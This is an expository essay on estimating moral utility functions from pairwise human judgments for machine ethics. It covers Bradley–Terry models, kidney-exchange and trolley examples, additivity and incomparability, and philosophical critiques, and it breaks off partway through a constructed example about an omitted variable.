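# Utility-function approaches to machine morality and the moral variables they cannot estimate

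## Utility functions over moral attributes and the ways a moral variable can escape estimation

Machine ethics is the study of how automated systems can make morally acceptable decisions. One approach uses tools from economics and statistics. Researchers describe each option open to a machine by a few attributes, such as a patient's age or the number of people standing on a track. They show people two options at a time and ask which one the machine should pick, which is called a pairwise comparison. From the answers they estimate a moral utility function, a rule that turns an option's attributes into a single number, with a higher number for a morally better option. The machine then applies the rule to cases that no respondent saw.

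The method doesn't require agreement on moral theory, and its output is easy to inspect because each attribute has a weight, the amount it adds to or subtracts from an option's score. But the method can account for a moral consideration only if somebody included it in the descriptions of the options and people's choices reveal how much it counts, and many considerations fail one or both of these conditions.

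Researchers have tested these approaches mainly on two kinds of case. One is the kidney exchange, a programme for patients who have a willing living donor whose kidney their body would reject. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimal example. A patient with blood type A has a donor of type B, and a patient of type B has a donor of type A. Neither donor can help their own patient, but if the pairs swap donors, both patients get a kidney. If a third pair joins, also with a type B patient and a type A donor, only one of the two type B patients can take part in the swap, and either choice gives two transplants. The exchange then needs some reason other than blood type to pick one patient. Without one, the choice depends on which solution the software happens to return.

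The other is the trolley-style dilemma, in which a runaway vehicle will hit one group of people or another and someone must choose which. Researchers interested in self-driving cars took it up, most famously in the Moral Machine, an online experiment. The dilemma is usefully artificial because the outcomes are certain, there are only two options, and everything the respondent knows about them is on the screen.

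### From choices to scores

People disagree with each other, and one person may answer the same question differently on another day, so no utility function reproduces every answer. Statisticians handle this by assuming that people choose the option with the higher utility after some random noise has crept in. Models built on that assumption are random-utility models. A common choice among them is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every option *i* has a positive score $p_i$, and the probability that a respondent picks *i* over *j* is

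$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An option with twice its rival's score therefore wins two comparisons in three.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the model with three imaginary patients. For each of the three possible pairs, 100 people say who should get the kidney. Patient *a* is chosen over *b* 63 times and over *c* 72 times, and *b* is chosen over *c* 58 times. Software then finds the scores that make these 300 answers most probable. With $p_a$ set to 1.00, the best fit is $p_b = 0.57$ and $p_c = 0.40$.

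| Comparison | Observed share | Share the scores imply |
|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 0.63 | 1.00 / 1.57 ≈ 0.64 |
| *a* over *c* | 0.72 | 1.00 / 1.40 ≈ 0.71 |
| *b* over *c* | 0.58 | 0.57 / 0.97 ≈ 0.59 |

The match is close but could not be perfect with these data, because the formula requires the odds of *a* over *c* to equal the odds of *a* over *b* multiplied by the odds of *b* over *c*. The observed odds of *a* over *b* are 63/37, about 1.70, and those of *b* over *c* are 58/42, about 1.38. Their product is 2.35, but the observed odds of *a* over *c* are 72/28, or 2.57. The formula has only two free numbers to fit three proportions, so the fit compromises among them. Up to rounding, the fitted scores still imply the observed totals of 135 wins in 200 comparisons for *a*, 95 for *b* and 70 for *c*.

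Only the ratios of the scores are meaningful. Multiplying all three scores by ten leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because the ten cancels from the top and bottom of each fraction, so *a*'s score could be set to 1.00 arbitrarily. Analysts often work with logarithms instead and define the utility as $u_i = \log p_i$. The probability then depends only on the difference $u_i - u_j$, and, as *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) notes, the data determine the utilities only up to an additive constant. Analysts therefore have to choose a convention, such as setting one option's utility to zero or making all the utilities sum to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends the sum-to-zero rule on statistical rather than moral grounds, because it minimizes the total variance of the estimates.

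The gap between two patients' scores grows with agreement about whom to choose, so the ratio of the scores does not measure the patients' relative moral importance. If 99 people in 100 would give the kidney to the slightly healthier of two otherwise identical patients, the scores would be 99 to 1, even if all 99 think the difference is slight. Freedman and colleagues raise this problem about their own survey, where the top patient profile scored more than four times as high as the runner-up. That gap reflects how rarely anyone passed over the top profile, and it does not imply that saving that patient matters four times as much.

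So far every option has had a score of its own, which becomes impractical once the descriptions grow. Three yes-or-no attributes give eight patient profiles and 28 pairs, few enough to put every pair to every respondent. Ten such attributes give 1,024 profiles and more than half a million pairs. The usual remedy is an additive utility function,

$$u(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

where $x_k$ is the option's value on attribute *k* and $w_k$ is that attribute's weight. Ten weights now cover all 1,024 profiles, including those that no respondent has compared. The price is an assumption: being 30 rather than 70 adds the same amount whatever else is true of the patient. There is a computational argument for paying it. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, consider utility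 functions that may take any shape at all so long as more of a good thing never makes an outcome worse. They prove that finding the best outcome for just two people with such functions can require an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. This is a good reason to want moral considerations to add up. It is no evidence that they do.

In the last step, the scores or weights go into a decision procedure. In a trolley-style case, the program simply spares the group with the higher utility. In a kidney exchange, an optimiser searches the feasible combinations of swaps for the one with the largest total score, within any limits its designers have set.

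### Where the programme came from

Much of this work goes back to a group at Duke University. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) argue that AI researchers have general methods for pursuing goals across applications but nothing comparable for moral choice, so each new system seems to need its own ad hoc rules. Most AI research also takes a plainly consequentialist view of good decisions, which can endorse things most people find immoral, such as killing a healthy patient whose organs would save five others. They propose two ways to improve on this.

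One approach extends game theory with moral concepts. Conitzer and colleagues use the trust game as their main example. Player 1 has $100 and may give any part of it back to the experimenter, who triples that part and passes it to player 2. Player 2 may then return any part of what he received. If player 1 gives back $50, player 2 gets $150, and if he returns $75, she ends up with $125. If both players cared only about their own money, player 2 would keep everything, and player 1, expecting this, would give back nothing. Real people generally do give money in both roles. Conitzer and colleagues think that simply adding concern for others to player 2's utility would miss why he owes player 1 something, which is that she trusted him. How much weight he should give her welfare depends on what she did earlier in the game, so one cannot assign the right utilities to the outcomes before solving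 it. In an earlier proposal, members of the group solve the game repeatedly and adjust the preferences after each pass, until player 2 wants player 1 to get back at least what she put in.

The other approach is machine learning. Psychologists and philosophers list morally relevant features, researchers use those features to describe dilemmas, people judge the dilemmas, and a program learns to generalise from their judgments. For a self-driving car, the features might include expected deaths and who was at fault. For allocating a kidney, they might include how urgently the patient needs it and how likely the patient's body is to reject it. Conitzer and colleagues concede that even in such narrow domains it is hard to know when the list is complete. They wonder, for instance, whether it should matter that a patient once gave a large sum to medical research.

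They acknowledge that maximising expected utility, the tool AI researchers would normally use, has been central to the field's progress, but say that by itself it "falls short for the purpose of moral decision making". It is a little surprising, then, that the second approach led to an optimiser that maximises a sum of scores, in the kidney study that several of them ran in 2016 and 2017. They did restrict how those scores could be used, and the restriction matters a good deal.

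### Three aims that look alike

Whether a fitted utility function is any good depends on what it is for, and the literature tends to run three purposes together.

A model meant to predict people's moral judgments succeeds when it matches their answers, even unreasonable ones. If respondents answer a dilemma differently when the same facts come in a different order, a good predictor reproduces the difference. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a system meant to make coherent moral judgments might need to avoid that behaviour. Matching people's answers is also a weaker achievement than matching their reasoning. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed people about their reasoning because they thought earlier work had checked the answers and neglected the process. They note that the standard method assumes stable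 preferences, often represented by a linear utility function, and they doubt that either the stability or the linear form suits moral questions.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that when many people's judgments are pooled, individual mistakes cancel out, so the aggregate could be morally better than any one contributor. They are responding to critics who say that a machine trained on human judgments can never improve on them. The argument works for idiosyncratic errors, but a prejudice that most respondents share remains after averaging. Freedman and colleagues grant that people show racial and gender biases which they themselves would want a machine to avoid. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) add that someone has to decide whose preferences to collect, how to measure them and how to combine them, and that these are moral decisions. They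 argue that aggregating preferences only moves the moral reasoning into these decisions, where it is harder to see.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher in the Duke group, describes a position somewhere in between. In an interview in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral?* he says the project tries to work out the computations behind people's moral judgments, correct them for what those people see as mistakes, and use the result to predict and suggest a judgment. Correcting judgments by people's own standards goes beyond prediction, but it can't fix errors that nobody recognises.

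The most modest purpose is to supply numbers to an algorithm that cannot run without them. Ravikumar, a machine-learning researcher who has worked on trolley-style data, notes in lecture slides that an algorithm needs a loss function, but thousands of years of moral philosophy offer only a qualitative picture of one. Most kidney exchanges already attach weights to possible transplants, and Freedman and colleagues write that a committee sets these weights in a process that is often opaque and ad hoc. A survey could therefore be useful without finding the moral truth, as long as it produced better weights than the committee. Even so, Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and advise against using its weights on real patients.

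Even if an algorithm needs numbers, someone still has to choose which ones. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that questions of the form "patient A or patient B?" confuse means with ends, because they ask the public to design the mechanism. They argue that the public should instead be asked what the mechanism should achieve over the years, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or a fairer spread of organs. Their method elicits weights on these system-wide outcomes and leaves the individual decisions to an optimiser.

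### Five ways out of the estimate

A moral variable may escape estimation because the descriptions of the options omit it or include only a proxy for it, because the choices don't provide enough information to estimate it, because it shares no scale with the other variables, or because it isn't a property of any single option. These categories are provisional rather than an established taxonomy, and a variable can fall into more than one.

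A moral variable escapes estimation most simply when nobody records it. Before their survey, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy morally ought to take into account. Eighteen mentioned whether the patient has dependents, such as small children, and only five listed this among the things a policy ought to ignore. Three other categories were mentioned far more often, so the survey's comparisons described patients by those three alone. Respondents who cared about dependents could not show it in their answers, so the fitted scores cannot measure how much dependents matter to them, however many people take part.

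Sometimes the variable is absent but a related one is present. The same survey gave a patient's age, 30 or 70, but not the expected years of life after the operation. A respondent who favours the 30-year-old may be thinking of the years ahead. She may also feel that the older patient has already had a fair share of life, or be imagining young children not mentioned in the description. The weight on age combines all of these reasons. This does little harm when predicting answers to similar questions, and may even improve the predictions. It causes errors when age no longer tracks what the respondent cares about, as with a 30-year-old whose prognosis is poor. The program still adds the full bonus for youth, but a respondent who cared about years of life would not.

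A third failure can occur even when every attribute is listed. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine a single value for it, and some quantities that an algorithm needs are not identified. In the example of the three imaginary patients, suppose the surgeons can treat either *a* alone or *b* and *c* together. The scores add up to 1.00 for *a* and 0.97 for *b* and *c*, so a program that maximises the total would treat *a*. If each score is replaced by its square root, the totals become 1.00 and 1.39, and the program would treat *b* and *c* instead.

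No number of pairwise choices between single patients can decide between these sets of scores. To see why, let the amount of noise vary, so that the probability of choosing *i* over *j* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{p_i^{\beta} + p_j^{\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means less noise. The original scores with $\beta = 1$ and their square roots with $\beta = 2$ imply exactly the same answers. Fixing $\beta$ at 1, as the basic formula does, makes the ambiguity disappear from the output without resolving it. Questions that set one patient against two would help. Freedman and colleagues had asked none, and for that reason they let the scores do nothing except break ties among solutions that already treat the largest possible number of patients. This is the restriction mentioned earlier. Without it their program might have traded lives at a rate that no respondent ever endorsed.

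Other considerations are hard to place on a common scale. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, imagine a survey respondent choosing whether a trolley hits her mother or 1,000 strangers. She wants both to save as many people as possible and to protect her family, and she may have no authoritative way to rank these aims. If the survey forces a choice, she will still pick an answer. They contrast this with a choice between running over a plastic bag and an old sandwich, where nothing important favors either option. A Bradley–Terry model represents both situations as two options with nearly equal scores, because its formula uses only the difference between scores. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sees this as a general difficulty for utility functions whenever a system must pursue several independent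 objectives that do not reduce to one another. Baum and Slavkovik offer dignity and truth as a possible pair of such objectives.

A defender of utility functions could reply that people in such situations do eventually choose, and that the number of strangers at which the daughter would change her answer reveals her exchange rate, even if she doesn't like to think of it as one. This reply is strong if such a number exists and is stable. If it changes from week to week, or with the wording of the question, the estimate reflects the occasion more than her values. Whether a stable number exists is an empirical question that philosophy alone can't settle.

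The last group consists of variables that do not belong to any single option. Past conduct is the easiest of these to handle. What player 2 owes in the trust game depends on what player 1 did before, and a list of final payoffs leaves that out. Designers can often fix this by turning history into an attribute. The main US kidney exchange, for example, already considers whether a patient has previously donated an organ. Rights are harder to handle this way. A designer can add an attribute that marks options which kill somebody to use his organs, but an additive function gives that attribute a finite weight. The function will therefore favor the killing if it saves enough patients, which people who believe in rights usually mean to rule out.

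Adding another attribute to the utility function won't capture a demand on the overall pattern of decisions. Suppose a respondent wants a self-driving car's rule to avoid placing a disproportionate share of the harm on any protected group. She is asked about one crash, with a member of such a group on the left and someone else on the right. Sparing the person on the left may make the rule more or less proportional, depending on whom it spares in all the other crashes, which the question doesn't tell her. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable. They prove that in the extreme case, where the rest of the rule could equally well favor either choice, the priority has no effect on her answers, at least under their model of how people respond. A researcher who fits a Bradley–Terry model to those answers may get an excellent fit and conclude that she doesn't care about proportionality.

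## Which moral views a utility function can represent

A demand for proportional treatment applies to a whole decision rule, so no score for a single option can express it. Some moral views about single options also cannot be represented by a utility function, and how many depends on the requirements the function must meet. The weakest requirement is that better options get higher numbers and equally good options get the same number. A stricter requirement is that each number be the sum of separate contributions, as in most models that researchers fit.

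### When a function exists

A ranking is complete if, for any two options *x* and *y*, either *x* is at least as good as *y* or *y* is at least as good as *x*. It is transitive if *x* is at least as good as *z* whenever *x* is at least as good as *y* and *y* is at least as good as *z*. Every complete and transitive ranking of a finite set has a utility function. One such function assigns each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If *x* is at least as good as *y*, then by transitivity *x* is also at least as good as every option counted for *y*, so its number is no lower. If *x* is strictly better than *y*, its number is higher, because *x* is counted for itself but not for *y*.

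Eight patient profiles can be ranked without ties in 40,320 ways. A utility function can represent every one of these rankings, including those most people would find monstrous. So for a small number of profiles, the existence of a utility function shows only that a moral view is consistent.

A utility function that represents a moral view may not exist when the options vary along a continuum. The standard example, which the economist Gerard Debreu gave in 1954, is the lexicographic ordering. It works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only if the first letters are the same. A moral version might describe each option by the risk *r*, from 0 to 1, that it violates somebody's rights, and by whether a patient gets a kidney. The option with the lower risk always ranks higher, and the kidney matters only when the risks are equal.

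Suppose this ranking had a utility function *u*. At any given risk *r*, the option with the kidney scores higher than the option without it, so some fraction (a rational number) lies between the two scores. At any higher risk *s*, both options are worse than both options at *r*, so the gap between the scores at *s* lies entirely below the gap at *r* and contains a different fraction. Each risk level therefore has its own fraction. But risk can be any real number between 0 and 1, and there are more of these than fractions, so *u* cannot exist.

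The ranking is not continuous. An option that has a risk of 0.1 and provides a kidney ranks below every option in a series that provides no kidney but has risks of 0.09, 0.099, 0.0999 and so on. Yet it ranks above the option that the series approaches, which has a risk of 0.1 and provides no kidney. Continuity rules out such jumps, and Debreu showed that every complete, transitive and continuous ranking has a utility function if each option is a point with finitely many real coordinates.

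Absolute priorities survive more easily when everything comes in whole numbers. If *v* is the number of rights violations and *n* the number of lives saved, the function

$$u(v,n) = -v + \frac{n}{n+1}$$

puts rights first without exception, because the contribution from lives never reaches 1. It is even additive. The complaint that a finite weight on rights gives way once enough lives are at stake applies to functions in which each life adds the same amount. Even those can imitate an absolute ban up to a limit. If no decision ever involves more than 100 lives, it is enough to make one violation count as much as 101 lives. By the same token, answers to cases with at most 100 lives cannot reveal whether a respondent holds an absolute ban or just a very strong one.

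Kidney exchanges deal with finitely many patients, so Debreu's example poses little problem for them. People can still reasonably dispute the form of the utility function and the content of its attributes.

### When the contributions add up

A set of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the ranking of options that differ only in that set never depends on the levels at which the rest are fixed. If this holds for every set, the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, presents the central result that with three or more attributes that vary continuously and all matter, a continuous ranking has an additive utility function exactly when the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. Two attributes must also meet a condition on how they trade off. For yes-or-no attributes,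 mutual preferential independence is always necessary for an additive utility function. It is sufficient with up to four attributes, but Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found in 1959 that it can be insufficient with five.

A respondent's ranking violates this condition if she puts an urgent patient first when the transplant is likely to work but not when it is likely to fail, because she would rather spare him surgery in what may be his last weeks.

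| Patient | Utility |
|---|---|
| Urgent, good chance of success | 4 |
| Not urgent, good chance | 3 |
| Not urgent, poor chance | 2 |
| Urgent, poor chance | 1 |

The numbers form a valid utility function, but no additive function gives the same ranking, because the top two rows require a positive weight on urgency and the bottom two a negative one. The usual remedy is an interaction term, an extra weight that applies only when two attributes occur together. With $U = 1$ for an urgent patient and $G = 1$ for a good chance, $u = 2 - U + G + 2UG$ reproduces the table.

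A sum can rank options correctly even when some variables interact. For example, if a transplant's value is the years of life it gives multiplied by their quality, the logarithm of that value is a sum and ranks the options identically. But the Bradley–Terry model ties the probability of each answer to the difference between two utilities, so replacing the utilities with their logarithms changes the predicted answers. A sum can therefore fit a survey badly even though it would put every patient in the right order.

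### Kagan, Kamm and Dancy

Philosophers have their own reasons to distrust adding up moral factors. James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight of its own. In one of his cases, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. In the other, Jones plans to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. The cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die. Smith's behaviour seems no worse than Jones's, and Rachels drew his conclusion from this.

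Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked this style of argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he objects that it requires a morally relevant factor to make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This presupposes that an act's moral status is a sum of separate contributions. Self-defence shows how that assumption could fail. Suppose a death counts triple if a person causes it and once if they merely allow it, and the result is multiplied by zero if the victim was a murderous attacker whom nothing else would have stopped. Causing a bystander's death then scores 3 and allowing it scores 1, but with the attacker both score 0. Anyone who looked only at attackers would conclude that the distinction between doing and allowing is irrelevant. No rescaling turns this ranking into a sum, because switching from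 allowing a death to causing it makes a difference when the victim is a bystander but none when the victim is the attacker.

A survey question that varies one attribute and holds the rest fixed is the same kind of comparison as Rachels's, so Kagan's warning applies to it. If respondents ignore an attribute in one setting, that is evidence about that setting, not necessarily about others. But his argument is not an objection to utility functions in general, because the multiplication in the example, with its sign reversed, is a utility function that a model with interaction terms can fit.

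Frances Kamm draws the more general lesson that a property can have different effects in different contexts, which she calls the principle of contextual interaction. She uses it to argue that one matched pair of cases in which killing is worse than letting die would show that the two differ in themselves, but a pair in which they seem equally bad does not show that they are equal, because the context may be hiding a difference. The obvious objection is that the context could also create a difference. Kamm can answer that careful matching rules this out, but that puts a great deal of trust in judgments about unusual cases. Norcross (2008), discussing one of her books, objects to how much weight she gives such judgments. Experimenters can use the principle more modestly, by asking the same question in several contexts before they treat a weight as general.

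Jonathan Dancy goes further, arguing for holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. If Ann borrowed a book from Ben, that is normally a reason for her to return it to him, but it stops being one if she discovers that he stole it from the library. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed describe their own weighing in similar terms, but Dancy's claim is about the reasons themselves, whatever people think.

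Dancy's critics reply that holism is compatible with definite rules, such as "Return what you borrowed, unless the lender stole it." A utility function can represent this rule with one weight for returning a borrowed book and an interaction term that cancels the weight when the lender stole it. This works if the exceptions are few and somebody can list them. Ten yes-or-no attributes need ten weights, another 45 if every pair may interact, and 1,023 altogether if every combination may matter. If Dancy is right that exceptions have further exceptions without end, a utility function over completely described situations could still exist, but no finite list of attributes would be enough to extend it to new cases.

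The other way to keep the utility function additive is to change the attributes. If an analyst replaces "killing" with "unjustified killing", self-defence is no longer a counterexample. The sum is then correct, but somebody has to do the hard part, deciding which killings are unjustified, before the program can add anything.

### Recasting theories as rankings of outcomes

Redescription is also the main tool in a long debate about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. To "consequentialize" a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes under which consequentialism gives the same verdicts. According to Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, the strategy is simply to build whatever counts as relevant under the rival theory into the consequences. If breaking promises is wrong, a broken promise is a bad consequence. If the prohibition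 is absolute, the badness of a broken promise gets lexical priority over everything else. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this can work for any plausible theory.

Moral views are hard to represent with a utility function when they depend on who does what. Most people think that Abe shouldn't break a promise even to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, yet two broken promises are presumably worse than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that defenders of such representations usually respond by giving each agent a separate ranking of outcomes. A bystander has no good reason to prefer that Abe keep his word, but Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs.

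Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proved that the strategy has limits. He is generous to the other side and lets "the good" mean whatever ought to be maximised. Write $R_i(A)$ for the options that agent *i* may permissibly choose from a finite menu *A*. Brown counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking such that $R_i(A)$ always consists of the top-ranked options. He then shows that this is equivalent to three conditions:

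- Agent neutrality: $R_i(A)$ is the same for every agent.
- No moral dilemmas: $R_i(A)$ is never empty.
- Dominance: if *x* is right and *y* is wrong on some menu, then *y* is wrong on every menu that includes *x*.

Most of the proof derives a ranking from the verdicts on pairs. We say that *y* is at least as good as *x* whenever *y* is permissible on the menu {*x*, *y*}. The ranking is complete because no pair is a dilemma. For transitivity, suppose that *y* is at least as good as *x* and *z* is at least as good as *y*, but *z* is not at least as good as *x*. Then only *x* is right on {*x*, *z*}, so by dominance *z* is wrong on {*x*, *y*, *z*}. If *y* were right on that larger menu, *y* would dominate *z*, but *z* is right on {*y*, *z*}. So *y* is also wrong there, and by the same reasoning so is *x*, which leaves nothing right on the menu and violates the second condition.

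Familiar theories violate each condition. Abe's duty to keep his own promises breaks agent neutrality. An absolute prohibition on violating rights leads to dilemmas if a person sometimes can't avoid violating some right. Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance is one on which an act is right if it produces at least 0.8 times as much well-being as every alternative. If the available outcomes are worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so an agent may choose 100 or 120 but not 80. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the threshold falls to 80, so the agent may choose 80 even though 100 is still available.

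Defenders have answers to some of these objections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier calls theories with dilemmas implausible, while Martin Peterson would allow circular rankings, in which *A* beats *B*, *B* beats *C* and *C* beats *A*, so that every option is beaten and hence wrong. A circular ranking gives the right verdicts but has no utility function, because *A*'s number would have to be higher than itself. Brown also objects that if each agent has a separate ranking, the verdicts no longer single out one ranking, because nothing fixes how Abe's outcomes compare with Bert's. This objection hardly matters for a machine, which is one agent and needs only its own ranking.

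### Whether the recasting helps a machine

In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder (2017) holds that whether one should recast a moral theory as consequentialist is a more important question than whether one can. For machine ethics, the answer depends on what the machine can estimate. The general procedure for consequentializing a theory starts from its verdicts and ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcomes of its impermissible alternatives. Somebody who already has all the verdicts doesn't need the ranking to recover them, whereas a machine needs a ranking because it lacks the verdicts on new cases.

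Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, illustrate the difficulty with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest doesn't take the biggest piece of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, she may take either the medium or the small one. Offered only the medium and the small, she may take only the small one. No ranking of the pieces fits both verdicts, since the first requires medium and small to tie and the second requires small to rank higher. One can fix this by treating "medium piece when a big one is available" as a different option from "medium piece when it isn't". But Dietrich and List point out that if every option includes its entire context, some ranking fits any set of verdicts, and that ranking is only a cumbersome list of the verdicts.

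A Bradley–Terry model cannot predict choices in new pairs if it treats a patient profile as a new option in each pair where it appears. Eight profiles form 28 pairs, so the model has 56 scores to estimate, and each option is compared with only one other. The model fits these comparisons perfectly, but they determine only the ratio of scores within each pair, not across pairs.

Dietrich and List propose a middle course, representing a moral theory by the properties that matter in each context and a rule for which sets of properties outweigh others. Some properties depend on the other options on the menu, such as being the biggest piece on offer. One such property, having at least 0.8 times the well-being of every alternative, is enough to represent Brown's example. A program can easily compute these properties, so dependence on the menu is not in itself an obstacle. But if the theorist may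 use any property, this method can also represent every possible set of verdicts. Dietrich and List therefore consider restricting which properties are allowed. In practice, the people who choose a survey's attributes make that restriction.

One use of consequentializing comes close to what machine ethics needs. Seth Lazar, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recasts his own non-consequentialist theory so that he can apply decision theory to it. He starts from verdicts in cases where all the facts are known and derives verdicts for cases where they aren't. This gives new guidance, but it requires more than a ranking. Suppose *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*. Whether a coin toss between *A* and *C* is better than a guaranteed *B* depends on how far apart the three are in value, which the theory or the respondents must supply.

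### The runaway train

Conitzer and colleagues give an example of a moral difference that a description of outcomes leaves out. A runaway train will kill player 2 unless player 1 diverts it to another track, where it will kill player 3. Game theorists draw such a situation as a tree, with a branch for each of player 1's possible actions and a list of payoffs at the end of each branch. If a death counts as −100, leaving the train alone gives (0, −100, 0) and diverting it gives (0, 0, −100), with the payoffs listed in order for players 1, 2 and 3.

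Swapping the names of players 2 and 3 swaps the two branches. The branches differ in no other way, because their labels are formally not part of the game. Any rule that depends only on the payoffs and doesn't favour people by name must therefore rate the two actions equally. But many philosophers and non-philosophers think diverting the train is wrong, because it kills someone, whereas leaving it alone lets someone die.

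To fix this, Conitzer and colleagues propose marking one action at every decision point as the passive one, so that a utility function can subtract an amount *k* for any other action. With $k = 250$, diverting a train to kill one person scores −350, so player 1 should divert it only if it would otherwise kill at least four. A researcher could estimate *k* from respondents' answers by varying the number of people on the first track.

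However, someone has to assign the mark. Leaving a train alone is clearly passive, but a self-driving car steers and brakes all the time, and it is unclear whether staying in its lane at constant speed counts as doing nothing. A fixed *k* is also open to Kagan's objection, because it penalises pushing away a murderous attacker as heavily as pushing a bystander.

Conitzer and colleagues add that what a person deserves may require a further extension. If desert depends on what players did earlier in the game, a method that looks at the history of play might capture it. If it depends on something outside the game, such as a previous criminal conviction, the game tree doesn't contain it. A designer can add a person's record as an attribute, but must then decide how much of the person's life to include.

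### Options that resist comparison

All the results so far assume completeness. The best-known argument against it is the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both developed. Suppose patient *A* would gain ten years from a kidney, and patient *B* would gain six but once donated a kidney to a stranger. A respondent judges that neither has the better claim. Patient *A⁺*, who is just like *A* but would gain 10.1 years, has a slightly better claim than *A*. If *A* and *B* were equal, *A⁺* would also have a better claim than *B*. But the respondent still judges that neither *A⁺* nor *B* has the better claim. So *A* and *B* weren't equal, and since neither was better, completeness fails. A single utility function can't reproduce these judgments, because $u(A) = u(B)$ and $u(A^+) > u(A)$ imply $u(A^+) > u(B)$.

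Raz concludes that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. A sceptic would say that one of the patients has the better claim but the respondent can't tell which, or that "better" is too vague to settle the matter. The sceptic's view preserves completeness but doesn't help anyone estimate the ranking from that respondent's answers.

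The pattern can also show up in survey data. If 95 people in 100 choose *A⁺* over *A*, and half choose *A* over *B*, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that 95 in 100 should also choose *A⁺* over *B*, because the odds multiply. If the share is close to 50 in 100, the model is wrong. That alone wouldn't establish incomparability, because answers might just be noisier when the patients differ in more ways.

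John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of expected utility, conceded in 1944 that people may be unable to rank every pair of options. They suggested a many-dimensional notion of utility for such cases but didn't work it out. In 1962 Robert Aumann studied a simpler substitute, a single function that gives one option a higher expected utility than another whenever the person considers it better, and the same expected utility whenever the person considers them equally good. If the person can't rank two options, the function may rank either one higher. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, object that nobody can recover the original preferences from such a function, because it doesn't show which pairs the person couldn't rank.

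Their alternative is a set of utility functions. For lotteries *p* and *q*, meaning options with uncertain results,

$$p \succeq q \quad \text{if and only if} \quad E_p(u) \ge E_q(u) \ \text{ for every } u \text{ in the set } \mathcal{U}$$

where $E_p(u)$ is the expected value of *u* under *p*. Dubra and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of possible results, an incomplete but transitive ranking has such a representation exactly when it satisfies a continuity condition and the independence axiom. By that axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion never reverses their order.

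Two utility functions are enough for the patients. One counts a past donation as worth one year of life, and the other counts it as worth nine.

| Patient | Donation worth 1 year | Donation worth 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 10 | 10 |
| *A⁺* | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| *B* | 7 | 15 |

Both functions rank *A⁺* above *A*, but they disagree about how *B* compares with each. An Aumann utility must use a single exchange rate. At four years per donation, *A* and *B* both score 10 and *A⁺* scores higher than *B*, although the respondent never ranked *A⁺* above *B*. Dubra and colleagues also show how far the set of functions is unique. Here the ranking determines the range of exchange rates, from one to nine, but adding a function with a rate of five would not change the ranking.

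A single function has an advantage: maximising it always leads to an option that the person does not rank below any other, so a program that must choose makes no error by her standards. A program with a set of functions still needs a way to choose when they disagree, such as drawing lots or asking a human.

Brown argues that when rankings are incomplete, consequentialists should count an option as permissible if nothing available is better, even if it isn't at least as good as everything else. Applied to the patients, this rule violates his dominance condition. When all three are available, *B* is permissible but *A* is not, because *A⁺* is better than *A*. Without *A⁺*, both *A* and *B* are permissible. Brown also shows that, under this rule, verdicts about permissibility can't be used to distinguish a tie from a gap in the ranking, because turning every tie into a gap leaves the same options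 permissible. A survey that forces respondents to pick one patient also fails to record gaps, which is why some researchers let people answer that they can't decide.

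## What a missing moral variable does to the estimates and the decisions

Even if a utility function captures a respondent's moral views and she answers every question according to it, a researcher who fails to record one of its attributes will usually misjudge how much the others matter to her. A small constructed example shows how large the error can be.

### A constructed example

All respondents give a patient 1 point for being young and 2 points for having dependents, so that

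$$u = Y + 2D$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a young patient and 0 for an old one, and $D$ is 1 for a patient with dependents and 0 for anyone else. They choose with Bradley–Terry noise, so they pick patient *i* over patient *j* with probability $\sigma(u_i - u_j)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The respondents know which patients have dependents. The researcher has a record of each patient's age and nothing else.

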